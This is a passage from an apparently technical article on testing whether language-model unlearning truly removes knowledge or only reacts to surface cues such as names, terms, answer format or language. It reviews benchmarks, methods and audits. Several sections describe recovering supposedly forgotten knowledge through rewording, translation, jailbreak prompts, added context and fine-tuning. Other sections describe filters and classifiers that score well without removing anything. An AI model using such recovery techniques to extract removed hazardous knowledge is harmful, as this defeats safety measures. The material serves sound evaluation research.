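# Perturbation tests for surface-cue dependence in unlearned language models

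## What unlearning is and how it can depend on surface cues

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge but keeps the rest. Researchers apply it to large language models because these models can reproduce private details, passages from copyrighted books and information that would help someone build a weapon. The most direct solution would be to train a new model without the data containing that knowledge, but this is too expensive at the scale of current models. Most unlearning methods therefore give the existing model a short round of further training.

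After unlearning, a model can retain the knowledge but still fail the usual test because its behaviour now depends on a superficial feature of the question, such as a name or the multiple-choice layout. A surface cue is any feature of wording, surrounding text, language or format that can change without changing the knowledge needed to answer. A perturbation is a controlled edit to a test question that changes one such cue, and a model's cue-sensitivity is how much its answers change as a result.

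### The forget set, the retain set and the ideal result

An unlearning task starts with a forget set, which covers the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which covers the knowledge to keep. Researchers use both terms for training text and for test questions, which obscures a possible difference between the two. For example, the training text may be scientific papers while the test consists of multiple-choice questions. A target question is one whose answer belongs to the knowledge to remove, and a benign question is one whose answer the model should retain.

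Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) write in *Negative Preference Optimization* that an unlearned model should ideally behave as if the forget set had never been part of its training. A reference model trained without the forget set shows this behavior, which differs from refusal. When Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked such a model in *Position* to name an invented author born in Astana in 1952, it produced a fluent sentence about historical fiction but gave no name.

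In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) say that exact unlearning requires the unlearned model's parameters to follow the same probability distribution as those of a retrained model. Agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough. They distinguish removal from behavioural suppression, which blocks an output while the influence of the data may remain recoverable, so a refusal alone does not establish removal. Most large models have no retrained reference model to compare with, so Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, adopt the working goal that the model should no longer memorise the forget set and should preserve everything else. Evaluators check this by asking the model questions, so the result can depend on how the questions are worded.

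### Five benchmarks

*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books from a language model. Afterwards, the model's answer for Harry's two best friends was "a talking cat and a dragon". The paper tested the model with 300 questions about the series, scored by GPT-4, and used standard benchmarks to check its other abilities.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 fictional authors, with 20 question-answer pairs each. It fine-tuned models on all of them, then set the task of forgetting 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because these authors exist nowhere else, a copy fine-tuned only on the remaining ones has never seen the forgotten ones and is a true reference model.

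*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) measures hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security with 3,668 four-option questions. Li, Pan and colleagues want unlearning to lower accuracy on these questions towards 25%, the chance level, without changing scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

*RWKU* (2024) targets 200 famous people, with 13,131 questions about them and 11,379 about neighbouring knowledge. It names the people to forget but supplies no forget text, so developers have to generate their own.

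*MUSE* (2024) uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels as forget text, and tests both word-for-word reproduction and question answering. Its retain set for the novels comes from a Harry Potter fan wiki, so the same names occur in both the forget and retain sets.

### How the methods work, and which cues they could pick up

**Gradient ascent and NPO.** Ordinary training lowers a loss, the negative log-probability of the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set, so the known answer becomes less and less probable. The loss has no ceiling. Zhang and colleagues showed that the updates can keep their size even after an answer has gone, until the model produces gibberish on every subject. Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), makes the updates fade. Write $r$ for the probability of the forget-set answer under the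 current model divided by its probability under the base model, meaning the same model before unlearning. NPO minimises the average of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)$$

over the forget set, where $\beta$ is a positive constant. Differentiating gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. That factor is 1 at the start. With $\beta=1$ it has dropped to about 0.02 by the time the answer is a hundred times less probable than before.

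Both losses depend only on particular answer strings following particular questions. A model can lower them by failing on a name or sentence pattern that recurs in the forget set. There is some evidence for each. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that when an unlearned model was given the stock phrasing of the answers to TOFU-style questions, it filled in the supposedly forgotten keyword about 90% of the time. This suggests that training had mostly suppressed the phrasing.

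Maharjan and Liu (2026) tested dependence on names in *ShadowBench* by unlearning Elon Musk from Qwen3-8B and then asking multiple-choice questions that describe him without naming him. NPO cut the word overlap between the model's replies and the correct answers to direct questions from 0.311 to 0.112, but the model still got 64.9% of the nameless questions right. The questions had been selected so that the base model got all of them right. The direct and nameless questions also differ in answer format, so the missing name may not explain the whole difference. With Llama-3-8B, accuracy on the nameless questions fell to between 35% and 40%, but accuracy on retained knowledge also fell, to roughly 37% to 52%, which looks like general damage.

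Refusal tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO) teach the model a substitute reply. For refusal tuning, Maini and colleagues paired each forget-set question with "I do not know the answer", or one of about a hundred variants, and trained on these pairs together with correct answers from the retain set. DPO treats the refusal as the preferred reply and the original answer as the rejected one, and raises the probability of the first against that of the second, relative to the base model. With either method, the model needs some signal for when to refuse. Forget and retain questions in TOFU share their style and subject matter, so the author's name is the obvious signal, and perhaps the easiest one to learn. The loss in plain refusal tuning doesn't measure whether the model has lost the underlying fact.

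**RMU.** Representation Misdirection for Unlearning works inside the network, where each token has an internal representation, a long list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. In the definition that Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, give, the loss at a chosen layer is

$$\alpha_f\,\lVert z_f - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha_r\,\lVert z_r - z_r^{\text{base}}\rVert^2$$

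averaged over the training texts. The left-hand term pulls the representations $z_f$ of forget-set tokens towards a fixed random direction $u$, scaled by $c$. The right-hand term holds the representations $z_r$ of retain-set tokens to their values in the base model, and the two $\alpha$ weights set the balance. Later layers then receive something close to noise whenever target text comes in.

The likely cue is technical vocabulary. For biosecurity, Li and colleagues drew the forget text from PubMed papers and the retain text from Wikipedia articles, because they had found while developing the method that it worked better when the two differed in kind. Vocabulary is nearly enough to tell a virology paper from an encyclopaedia entry. In the figures that Thaker and colleagues reproduce, RMU lowered the score of the model Zephyr-7B from 52.4% to 25.9% on MMLU virology but only from 68.1% to 63.2%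 on college biology. These results could reflect a boundary drawn by vocabulary or a real loss of knowledge, since elementary virology overlaps with the target. Benign questions that merely mention a virology term can help distinguish the two explanations. Dang and colleagues find that a single forget-set token in such a question can be enough to disrupt an unlearned model, and they compare the effect to a backdoor trigger.

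**Erasure of Language Memory (ELM)**, introduced in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024), trains a model to write about a topic like a novice. For each passage of forget text, the method computes next-token probabilities with no prefix, with a prefix that introduces an expert on the topic, and with a prefix that introduces a novice. The training target is the no-prefix probability multiplied by (novice probability / expert probability)$^{\eta}$, rescaled so that the targets sum to one, where $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. As an invented example, suppose the model gives "Ganymede" a probability of 0.6 as Jupiter's largest moon with no prefix, 0.8 after the expert prefix and 0.2 after the novice prefix. With $\eta=1$, the target before rescaling is 0.6 × (0.2 / 0.8) = 0.15. Small matrices added to the early layers are trained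 to reproduce these targets, while a retain term keeps the model's predictions on other text stable.

ELM's unlearning could depend on the topic keywords in its prefixes or on the format of its training passages, which are ordinary text of at most 700 characters. On Zephyr-7B, ELM lowered accuracy on WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.7% and MMLU accuracy by about two points. The effect therefore carried over from prose to multiple choice, which is some evidence against dependence on format. This result doesn't show whether the effect also carries over to other languages or to questions without the keywords.

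### Recovery and collateral failure

A model that depends on a surface cue makes two kinds of error. In recovery, it again answers target questions correctly when the cue changes. In collateral failure, it answers a benign question wrongly or not at all because the question contains a trigger term, a word or phrase common in the forget set that sets off the unlearned behaviour by itself.

| Question | Model without the knowledge | Cue-dependent model |
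|---|---|---|
| Target question, usual wording | Right only by chance | Right only by chance |
| Target question, cue changed | Right only by chance | Right (recovery) |
| Benign question, usual wording | Right | Right |
| Benign question with a trigger term | Right | Wrong or refused (collateral failure) |

When asked in English who Harry Potter is, the Harry Potter model said he was a British actor, writer and director. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) gives examples of the same question in Russian, which the model answered correctly by describing a fictional character from J. K. Rowling's novels. These few examples don't measure how often the knowledge can be recovered, but they suggest that unlearning did not remove it.

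Thaker and colleagues demonstrated collateral failure by joining two TOFU questions into one prompt. The answer to one was Nikolai Abilov, an author in the forget set, and the answer to the other was Adwoa Ampomah, an author in the retain set. The reference model got Abilov wrong and Ampomah right, as it should. A refusal-tuned model output only that it was not sure it could help, so it failed to give the retain-set answer. ECO, which uses a trained classifier to detect forget-set questions, made the opposite error and output both names.

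### How a name filter gets a near-perfect score

Ordinary evaluations cover only the two "usual wording" rows of the table, where the two models look identical. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate forget and retain questions.

Thaker and colleagues showed that a method can score well on TOFU without unlearning anything. They built a filter that searches the question and the model's reply for the exact full name of any author in the forget set and, if it finds one, replaces the reply with a fixed apology. Every fact about every author stays in the model's weights. The filter blocked 100% of forget questions when the task was to forget 1% or 5% of the authors, and 99.7% when it was 10%. It let through correct answers to 100% of the retain questions in all three settings.

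The filter works because of how Maini and colleagues made the data. They instructed GPT-4 to include the author's full name in each question, and the name appears in the question or answer of almost every pair. The filter's one miss was a pair that contained only a last name, which amounts to an accidental perturbation test. Deliberate tests are easy to write. If the TOFU author Carmen Montenegro is on the filter's list, the filter lets through the answer "historical fiction" to "What genre does Montenegro mostly write in?" but returns an apology to "Carmen Montenegro is flying to Paris; which country is she visiting?"

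TOFU's official measure of forgetting is stricter than a count of refusals. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to wrong answers and to a paraphrase of the right one, and tests statistically whether their ratios match those of the reference model. Thaker and colleagues concede that a fixed apology does not meet this standard, and the filter leaves the ratio undefined. But the measure rewords only the answer, so any cue in the question remains. Maini and colleagues had themselves raised the possibility that unlearning changes a model's outputs only around a particular query.

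A string search isn't unlearning, but a trained system can also rely on surface cues, as ECO's classifier did. The evaluation software for WMDP puts a line naming the subject in front of every question, and many of the retain subjects have "college" in their names while the forget subjects do not. The classifier used that word to separate the two sets perfectly. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, its accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing.

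When a method changes the weights, it is harder to tell whether the model has lost the information or only changed its output. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) uses the term "shallow unlearning" for a model that adapts its output without fully losing the influence of the forget set. It tests for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal representations whether a text belonged to the forget set. The probe found traces after all the major algorithms examined, 11 on TOFU and 4 on MUSE. A trace of membership doesn't establish that the model can still produce the fact, which has to be tested by asking for it in another way.

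## How the test items are built and matched

A second version of a question is informative only if it requires the same knowledge as the first and differs from it in one known way. Evaluators therefore pair a seed question in its usual wording with a copy that has one edit. Building a set of these pairs takes five steps.

1. Choose seed questions about the knowledge the developer meant to remove, and others about knowledge the model should keep.
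2. Put them to the base model and keep only those it answers correctly.
3. Edit each remaining question so that one surface cue changes.
4. Check that the correct answer is still the same.
5. Give both versions to the base model, the unlearned model and, where one exists, a reference model, with the same instructions and settings.

### Filtering the seed questions

Step 2 is needed because a model can't recover a fact it never learned. For *RWKU*, GPT-4 wrote more questions from Wikipedia passages than the benchmark needed. The researchers kept the ones LLaMA3 8B answered correctly, then checked those by hand.

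Such a filter is specific to one model. On the benchmark's question-answer items, LLaMA3-Instruct scored 76.4 before any unlearning, while the smaller Phi-3 Mini scored 47.4. The score is roughly the percentage of the correct answer's words that the reply reproduces in order. The questions therefore need to be filtered again before they are used to test Phi-3. *Confess What You Know* (2026) applies the same rule to the forget set, dropping question-answer pairs that the model does not reliably reproduce. In a trial on 20 TOFU authors, most of the dropped pairs did not belong in the forget set, but a stricter threshold also removed more of the true facts.

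Some multiple-choice seeds pass the filter only because the base model guessed correctly. Suppose it knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 four-option questions and guesses on the other 400. About 100 guesses will be right, so the filter keeps 700 questions, one in seven of which the model guessed. The base model will then get about 625 of the 700 edited versions right, or 89%, even if the edits made the questions no harder. Asking each seed twice with the options shuffled, and keeping only those answered correctly both times, reduces the lucky guesses to about 25 in 625.

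### The two-by-two design

Pairs of target questions can show recovery but not collateral failure. The full design crosses whether a question needs the target knowledge with whether the cue is present. In an invented example, a developer has tried to remove knowledge of photosynthesis, and the evaluator suspects that the model merely reacts to the word "photosynthesis". Each question has four options (four gases for the first two questions, four planets for the others), and the percentages are averages over many questions of the same kind.

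| Knowledge needed | Cue | Question | After real removal | With a keyword reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Present | Which gas do plants take in during photosynthesis? | About 25% | 25% or lower |
| Target | Absent | Which gas do plants take in when they use sunlight to make sugar? | About 25% | Near the base model's score |
| Benign | Present | After a lesson on photosynthesis, a pupil asks which planet is nearest the Sun. What is the right answer? | Near the base model's score | 25% or lower |
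| Benign | Absent | After a lesson on grammar, a pupil asks which planet is nearest the Sun. What is the right answer? | Near the base model's score | Near the base model's score |

A keyword reaction can push the score below 25% because refusals count as wrong answers.

No single row is enough for a diagnosis. A high score on the sunlight question could mean that unlearning did nothing, which the score on the photosynthesis question would reveal. A low score on the planet question after a photosynthesis lesson could come from general damage, in which case the score on the grammar version would also be low. Many models will fall between the two right-hand columns, for instance because some facts are gone and others are only hidden. The summary metrics are also computed from the four accuracies.

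A high score on the sunlight question is stronger evidence than a low one. "Plants" and "sunlight" are also common in texts about photosynthesis, so a model could score low because it reacts to those words, and the evaluator would mistake this for removal of the knowledge.

### One cue at a time, or several together

If two cues change at once and the unlearned answer reappears, the evaluator can't tell which cue mattered. Maharjan and Liu's comparison had this problem because their nameless questions also used a different answer format. Changing one cue at a time avoids the problem and needs only $k+1$ versions of each question for $k$ cues, while testing every combination needs $2^k$. With five cues, that is 6 versions instead of 32.

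But changing one cue at a time can miss a dependence that involves two. Suppose a model fails whenever a question contains the word "photosynthesis" or uses a four-option layout. Rewording the question leaves the layout in place, and changing the layout leaves the word. The model scores at chance on both tests, as if the knowledge were gone, and answers correctly only when both cues are changed.

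A reasonable compromise is to start with single changes, then change two cues at a time if the model still doesn't give the unlearned answers. With five cues, this takes up to 16 versions of each question: the original, 5 with single changes and 10 with paired changes. Each added edit could also make the question harder or change its meaning, so the paired versions need more checking.

### Checking that an edit is valid

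A reviewer who did not write the edit should confirm that the same answer is still correct, that no other option has become correct, and that the question is no harder to understand. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) tested whether edits made questions harder for people. For four language datasets, researchers answered at least 100 original questions and an edited version of each, and nobody answered questions they had edited. Human scores fell by three points or less on three of the datasets, but fell from 95.2 to 88.4 on the fourth, a reading test called Quoref. Harder questions may therefore explain some of the model's 15.1-point drop on Quoref.

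In **back-translation**, an evaluator checks a question translated into Spanish, for example, by translating it back into English and comparing the result with the original. This catches gross errors without a Spanish speaker. It can miss an awkward or ambiguous translation that still translates back into the right English, so it doesn't replace a fluent reviewer. Back-translation can also produce paraphrases, which Gardner and colleagues consider suitable for the easier kinds of edit.

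**Base-model accuracy on the edited items.** If the base model also fails on the edited items, either the edit is flawed or the model never had the ability they require. Thaker and colleagues used this control after replacing one wrong option in benign multiple-choice questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget data. They first removed 265 questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", where the new option might have been a correct answer. The base model's accuracy generally rose, presumably because the odd option was easy to rule out, while the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU fell to near chance. The edit had not made the questions harder, so the unlearning must have caused the fall.

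Dropping every pair whose edited version the base model gets wrong guarantees a perfect base score, but it hides how much harm the edits did. Evaluators should therefore report the base model's accuracy before any pairs are dropped on this basis.

Both items in a pair must also be scored against the same reference answer. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) shows that TOFU's official forgetting score depends heavily on whether the reference answer is the original or a paraphrase.

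A valid edit can still be too weak to reveal much. *LACUNA* (2026) gives scores for original and paraphrased questions about e-mail addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licences. In all 16 comparisons on the forget set, the exact-match scores for the two wordings differed by at most about two points. This is evidence against dependence on exact phrasing, but it is little help in judging dependence on names if the paraphrases kept them.

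### Items that developers do not see

A developer who can inspect the test can fit a method to it, deliberately or not, as the name filter for TOFU and ECO's classifier for WMDP showed. The survey *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) calls for a forgetting test set separate from the data used for unlearning, and notes that studies that remove a copyrighted corpus or specific samples tend not to have one.

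Holding back a random half of the questions is not enough to show that a method removed knowledge. Thaker and colleagues trained a simple classifier on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions to recognise forget questions, then applied it to the rest. With the classifier in place, the model's accuracy on the unseen biology questions was 31.7%, about the same as the 31.2% reported for RMU on the full set and far below the base model's 63.7%, even though the classifier had removed no knowledge from the model. When they trained the classifier on the WMDP forget and retain texts instead, it did no better than chance at sorting the multiple-choice questions, probably because scraped articles look so different from exam questions. They recommend keeping some question formats hidden from developers.

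The held-out split of a perturbation suite should withhold whole kinds of edit as well as some of the facts. Both halves of a pair should be on the same side of the split, since a developer who has seen one can easily guess the other.

### From behavioural tests to unlearning audits

Researchers used matched test questions before anyone applied them to unlearning. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed behavioural testing from software engineering, where testers check a program's outputs without looking at its code. Their tool, CheckList, arranges tests in a grid with language abilities as rows and three kinds of test as columns. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple questions with known answers. An invariance test edits the input in a way that should leave the output unchanged, and a directional test edits it in a way that should change the output in a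 known way. Templates with slots for names, verbs and objects generate the cases in bulk.

One CheckList invariance test swapped place names in tweets about airlines, which should not affect whether a tweet is positive or negative. One commercial model's prediction changed in 20.8% of cases. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

Gardner and colleagues made the opposite kind of edit. A contrast set is a group of small changes to one test question that usually change the correct answer but leave the surface patterns alone. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, a model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2 on the edited questions, and the model answered every question correctly in only 39.0% of the groups. The two-by-two design uses both ideas. Changing the photosynthesis question to the sunlight question is an invariance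 test, while changing it to a planet question that mentions photosynthesis keeps the cue but changes the knowledge needed, much as a contrast set would.

Gardner and colleagues also advise against looking at a model's outputs while writing edits, because this biases the items towards that model's quirks. Filtering seeds with a model need not conflict with this advice if the evaluator consults only the base model, before editing starts. Choosing edits because the unlearned model fails on them would exaggerate the failure rate. Gardner and colleagues recommend labelling each edit by type from the start. They also warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal a fault but cannot show that a model has none.

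In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich invited outsiders to probe their unlearned model. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran eight tests on it in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. None of the 17 earlier studies they surveyed had tested in another language.

The original measure, Familiarity, uses GPT-4 to judge whether the model's continuation of a passage contains details specific to Harry Potter. By this measure the unlearned model scored 77% below the original Llama-2. Four of the eight tests kept Familiarity and tried to raise it:

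- **Other languages.** With the prompts in Spanish and Russian, both models scored much lower and the unlearned one stayed behind. Lynch and colleagues took this as a sign that the unlearning carried over, but Llama-2's own weak results limit what the test can show.
- **Jailbreak prompts.** Prompts designed to get around the unlearning raised the score modestly.
- **Added context.** The opening lines of the first book or a plot summary, placed before the prompt, raised the score both in absolute terms and relative to Llama-2.
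- **Further training.** Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the books, brought the model close to Llama-2's original score.

In the most telling test, Lynch and colleagues replaced Familiarity with 1,239 trivia questions about the series, written by GPT-4. The unlearned model did slightly better than Llama-2 on the short-answer version, and the gap was small on the two-option version. Their explanation is that Eldan and Russinovich had trained the model to avoid the Harry Potter vocabulary that Familiarity counts, whereas a two-option question needs only the letter A or B. This is consistent with the result depending on the task, but the trivia questions also differed from the original prompts in content and scoring, so they don't form matched pairs.

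In one of the last three tests, simple classifiers could read the correct answers to easy questions equally well from both models' internal representations. In another, instructing Llama-2 to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter lowered its Familiarity, though not to the unlearned model's level. In the third, the unlearned model had lost Familiarity in four of five related domains, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films. The films result could reflect collateral failure or the loss of overlapping knowledge, and it's hard to tell which without benign questions matched for keywords.

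Later audits compare more methods at once. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* covers three datasets, six unlearning algorithms and five prompt-based audit methods.

### What four benchmarks vary

The standard benchmarks differ a lot in how many of these cues they vary themselves.

| Benchmark | Names or terms in the question | Language | Surrounding text | Task or answer format | Target names in benign questions |
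|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | No (rewords the answer only) | No | No | No | No |
| WMDP | No | No | No | No (four options only) | Not by design |
| MUSE | No | No | No | Passage continuation and question answering | Yes, in the books task |
| RWKU | Synonyms and aliases | French, German, Spanish | Added instructions, roles, background or an example | Fill-in-the-blank, short answer, multiple choice, reversed question | In some questions about neighbouring facts |

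RWKU has by far the widest range, and its questions on neighbouring facts come close to the benign row with the cue present. If the target is Stephen King, unlearning should remove who wrote *The Shining* but keep who plays Jack Torrance in the film. However, RWKU's main results are averages for each group of questions, and these differ even before unlearning. LLaMA3-Instruct began at 85.9 on fill-in-the-blank items and 76.4 on question-answer items, so a raw gap of nine points after unlearning would not show that unlearning had affected the two formats differently.

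### Generating items automatically

Writing edits by hand is slow. Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes per edit for most of their datasets, or roughly 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 edits. Two automatic approaches address different parts of the job.

In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) generate seed questions from the forget text. Their system, LUCID, first extracts facts from the forget and retain texts as triples, such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School). It then deletes every forget-set triple also found in the retain set, since the model should retain those facts. Finally, a language model writes questions about each remaining triple, with the source passage as context.

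| | MUSE News | MUSE Books |
|---|---|---|
| Facts extracted from the forget text | 24,763 | 41,123 |
| Facts left after removing shared ones | 16,912 | 27,254 |
| Questions generated | 69,609 | 111,855 |
| Extracted facts that MUSE's own questions cover | 0.78% | 7.11% |

Removing shared facts from the news data shrank the suite by 45%, from 126,224 questions to 69,609, but cut the number that unlearned models answered word for word by more than 70%. The models answered questions about shared facts far more often than the others, and counting those answers as failures would have made the unlearning look worse than it was. In the two-by-two design, such questions belong in the benign rows. LUCID detects only triples that match exactly, so it misses shared facts that are worded differently in the two texts.

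Jiang and colleagues say LUCID finds about a thousand times as many cases of remembered knowledge as MUSE does. Most of that difference comes from LUCID's larger number of questions. Before any unlearning, the model gave the exact answer to 33 of MUSE's 100 news questions (33%) and to 4,688 of LUCID's 69,609 (7%). LUCID has no seed filter, so most of its questions are ones the original model could not answer exactly. Comparing the unlearned model with the original is more informative. One form of gradient ascent lowered the number of exact answers on LUCID from 4,688 to 3,702, a reduction of only 21%.

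The facts also vary in quality. In a manual check of 100 passages from each dataset, 76% of the extracted news facts and 61% of the book facts were accurate, although the questions were almost always clear. LUCID's output is best treated as a large pool of seeds that still need filtering, review and editing.

Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, generate the reworded side instead. Their surrogate set consists of sentences that carry information from the forget set but look different to the model. They start by fine-tuning the base model further on the forget set. For each forget-set sentence, the base model writes a continuation, which the method then rephrases repeatedly, drawing each new word from the mixture

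$$w_1\,p_{\text{tuned}} + w_2\,p_{\text{base}}, \qquad w_1 > w_2,\quad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

where $p_{\text{tuned}}$ and $p_{\text{base}}$ are the next-word probabilities of the fine-tuned and base models. The larger weight favours words that the extra training made more likely. Between rephrasings, a search over words pushes the sentence away from the forget set in the model's internal representation.

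About 100 sentences are enough for the surrogate set, and each must pass three filters. Fine-tuning on the forget set must have raised the sentence's probability more than it raised the probability of at least a quarter of forget-set sentences. The sentence must be about as fluent as the forget set. Its average distance from its 100 nearest forget-set sentences must be at least 1.5 times the typical value within the forget set.

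Jia and colleagues tested three models, three forget sets and two unlearning methods (NPO and RMU), and scored each of the 18 unlearned models with seven measures of forgetting. In 77 of these 126 comparisons (61.1%), the average scores on the forget set and the surrogate set differed by more than half a standard deviation. Of the 42 comparisons for each forget set, 38 differed by this much for a fantasy novel, 22 for biosecurity text and 17 for toxic comments. The surrogate looked less forgotten in all but nine of the 77, and those nine were mostly on a single measure that adjusts for how compressible a text is.

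These results show that a good score on the forget set often doesn't extend to related text. They show less clearly whether the surrogate sentences expose retained knowledge. Most of the seven measures depend on the probability the model assigns to a sentence, and a language model tends to assign high probability to its own writing whatever it has learned. A reference model that had never seen the forget set would help to settle this, but the main comparison doesn't include one. For the novel, Llama-3 before fine-tuning was an obvious candidate, since the book came out after its training data ended. The method also changes vocabulary, phrasing and content together, so it can't identify which cue is responsible.

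Jia and colleagues warn developers against adding the surrogate sentences to the forget set and compare doing so to training on a validation set. A hundred sentences can reveal a flawed measure, but they are too few to cover everything a model could have learned from a novel.

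## Asking for the same fact without its usual name or technical terms

If a model fails on a target question because it reacts to a name or technical term, removing that word should restore the answer. Evaluators can move a question away from its usual wording in five ways, which differ in how much else they change. The examples below start with the mildest edit and assume that a developer has tried to remove knowledge about Mark Twain or about insulin.

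| Edit | Usual wording | Edited wording | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | In which state was Mark Twain born? | Which state was Mark Twain's birthplace? | Only the phrasing |
| Plain words for jargon | Which organ makes insulin? | Which organ makes the substance that lowers blood sugar? | The question is longer and less precise |
| Placeholder | Which organ makes insulin? | Substance S lowers blood sugar. Which organ makes substance S? | A definition comes first, and the format is unusual |
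| Alias | In which state was Mark Twain born? | In which state was Samuel Clemens born? | The model must know that both names belong to one person |
| Indirect description | In which state was Mark Twain born? | In which state was the author of *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* born? | The model must know a further fact and combine the two |

A paraphrase usually keeps the name, so it mostly tests dependence on phrasing. Replacing the term with plain words or a placeholder removes it without requiring the model to recall another fact. The researchers Doshi and Stickland have tried plain words on unlearned models. The definition must not give the answer away, as "the hormone from the pancreas" would. An alias is a weak test if it shares words with the usual name, like "Stephen Edwin King" for Stephen King. The reverse edit, putting the term into a harmless question, tests whether the model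 also fails on questions it should still answer.

### Paraphrases and aliases

*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) uses several of these edits to test models unlearned with thirteen methods. Its benchmark, UGBench, rewords questions from TOFU and from a Harry Potter set. It also edits questions from ZsRE, a collection of factual questions, in three other ways. For the question "Who is the son of Prince Charles?", one edit replaces his name with the alias Charles Philip Arthur George, another reverses the question to ask for Prince William's father, and the third asks for the birthday of Prince Charles's son.

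Wang and colleagues conclude that existing methods typically erase only the exact wording of the target knowledge, but their TOFU averages are evidence against this. The table gives word overlap with the correct answer for Llama-2-7B after forgetting 5% of the authors. ULD (unlearning via logit difference) trains a small assistant model on the forget set and subtracts its word scores from the main model's.

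| Model | Original questions | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 39.6 | 35.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 73.2 | 46.0 |
| NPO | 71.0 | 47.3 |
| ULD | 94.5 | 49.7 |

All thirteen methods scored lower on the reworded questions than on the originals. If unlearning had suppressed only the original wording, the scores should have risen. They probably fell because the TOFU models learned to recite full-sentence answers to the original questions, and rewording disrupts that recitation with or without unlearning. The base model's score on the reworded questions would show whether this explanation is right, but the comparison doesn't include it.

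Rewording can still recover the answer to a single question. When asked for the genre of the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the ULD model wrongly answered travelogues, but it gave the correct answer, French literature, when the question was reworded. On the Harry Potter questions, every method left Llama-2-7B with an overlap of at least 84 under both wordings, so there was little forgetting for a paraphrase to reverse.

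The ZsRE results look worse. With Phi-1.3B, the reference model scored 50.4 on questions with an alias. An instruction to act as if the subject were unknown brought the score down to 64.8, but the other twelve methods left it between 85.9 and 97.2. However, the table has no scores for the same facts under the usual name, so the methods may have failed with both names.

An additional experiment on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, does include the direct questions. Averaged over eight methods, the overlap was 58.6 on the original questions, about the same on paraphrases (60.1), and much higher (74.4) on questions that need one more step, like the one about the son's birthday. This comparison has no base-model row either. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ZsRE data beforehand, and it may have learned some of the longer answers directly.

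Their own method, PerMU, targets the words a model is most sensitive to, mainly the subject's name. It adds noise to the internal representation of these words so that the model can't recall the fact, then trains the model towards the resulting predictions minus a tenth of the noise-free ones. This worked well on TOFU, with an overlap of 34.9 on the original questions and 29.6 on the reworded ones. But on the ZsRE aliases PerMU still scored 86.5. This would be expected from a method that ties forgetting to a particular name, though the score under the usual name is again missing.

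### Questions in several steps

Writing indirect descriptions by hand requires finding out which facts about the target the model has learned. Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, extract these facts from the model before unlearning. For a target such as Stephen King, the base model answers a varied list of questions about him, and a language model turns the answers into triples like (Stephen King, wrote, The Shining). The procedure then repeats for every new name in the triples, using a breadth-first search, which covers everything one step from King before anything two steps away.

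Without a limit, the resulting graph would soon become unmanageable. Shah and colleagues therefore let the number of entities expanded at each depth shrink by a constant factor:

$$b_i = b_0\,\alpha^i$$

Here $b_0$ is the number of direct relationships found for the target and $\alpha$ is the decay factor. With $\alpha=0.8$, the graphs for people in RWKU averaged 57.6 nodes when built to depth one, 103.7 to depth two and 140.5 to depth three. The base model also judges which facts are relevant to the target and whether two names mean the same thing. If they do, the procedure merges their nodes. Building one graph takes between 228 and 1,942 model calls, but the same graph can be used to test any number of unlearning methods.

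Questions follow paths through the graph:

- **One step:** Who wrote *The Shining*? (Stephen King)
- **Two steps:** Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance? (Stephen King)
- **Three steps:** Who is married to the author of that book? (Tabitha King)

The graphs contained the facts behind 78.1% of RWKU's 13,131 questions and 65.9% of TOFU's 4,000. An open-ended question counted as covered if the graph had at least one of its answers. This is good but incomplete coverage for a method that doesn't use the benchmarks' questions or any outside text.

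Shah and colleagues tested twelve unlearning variants. Nine come from applying gradient ascent, DPO and NPO in three ways each: alone, with ordinary training on a retain set, and with a penalty for departing from the base model's predictions on that set. The other three are ULD, a prompt instructing the model to behave as if the target were unknown, and task vectors. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights.

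The table shows the average accuracy of the twelve variants, with the base model's accuracy in brackets.

| Model and targets | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
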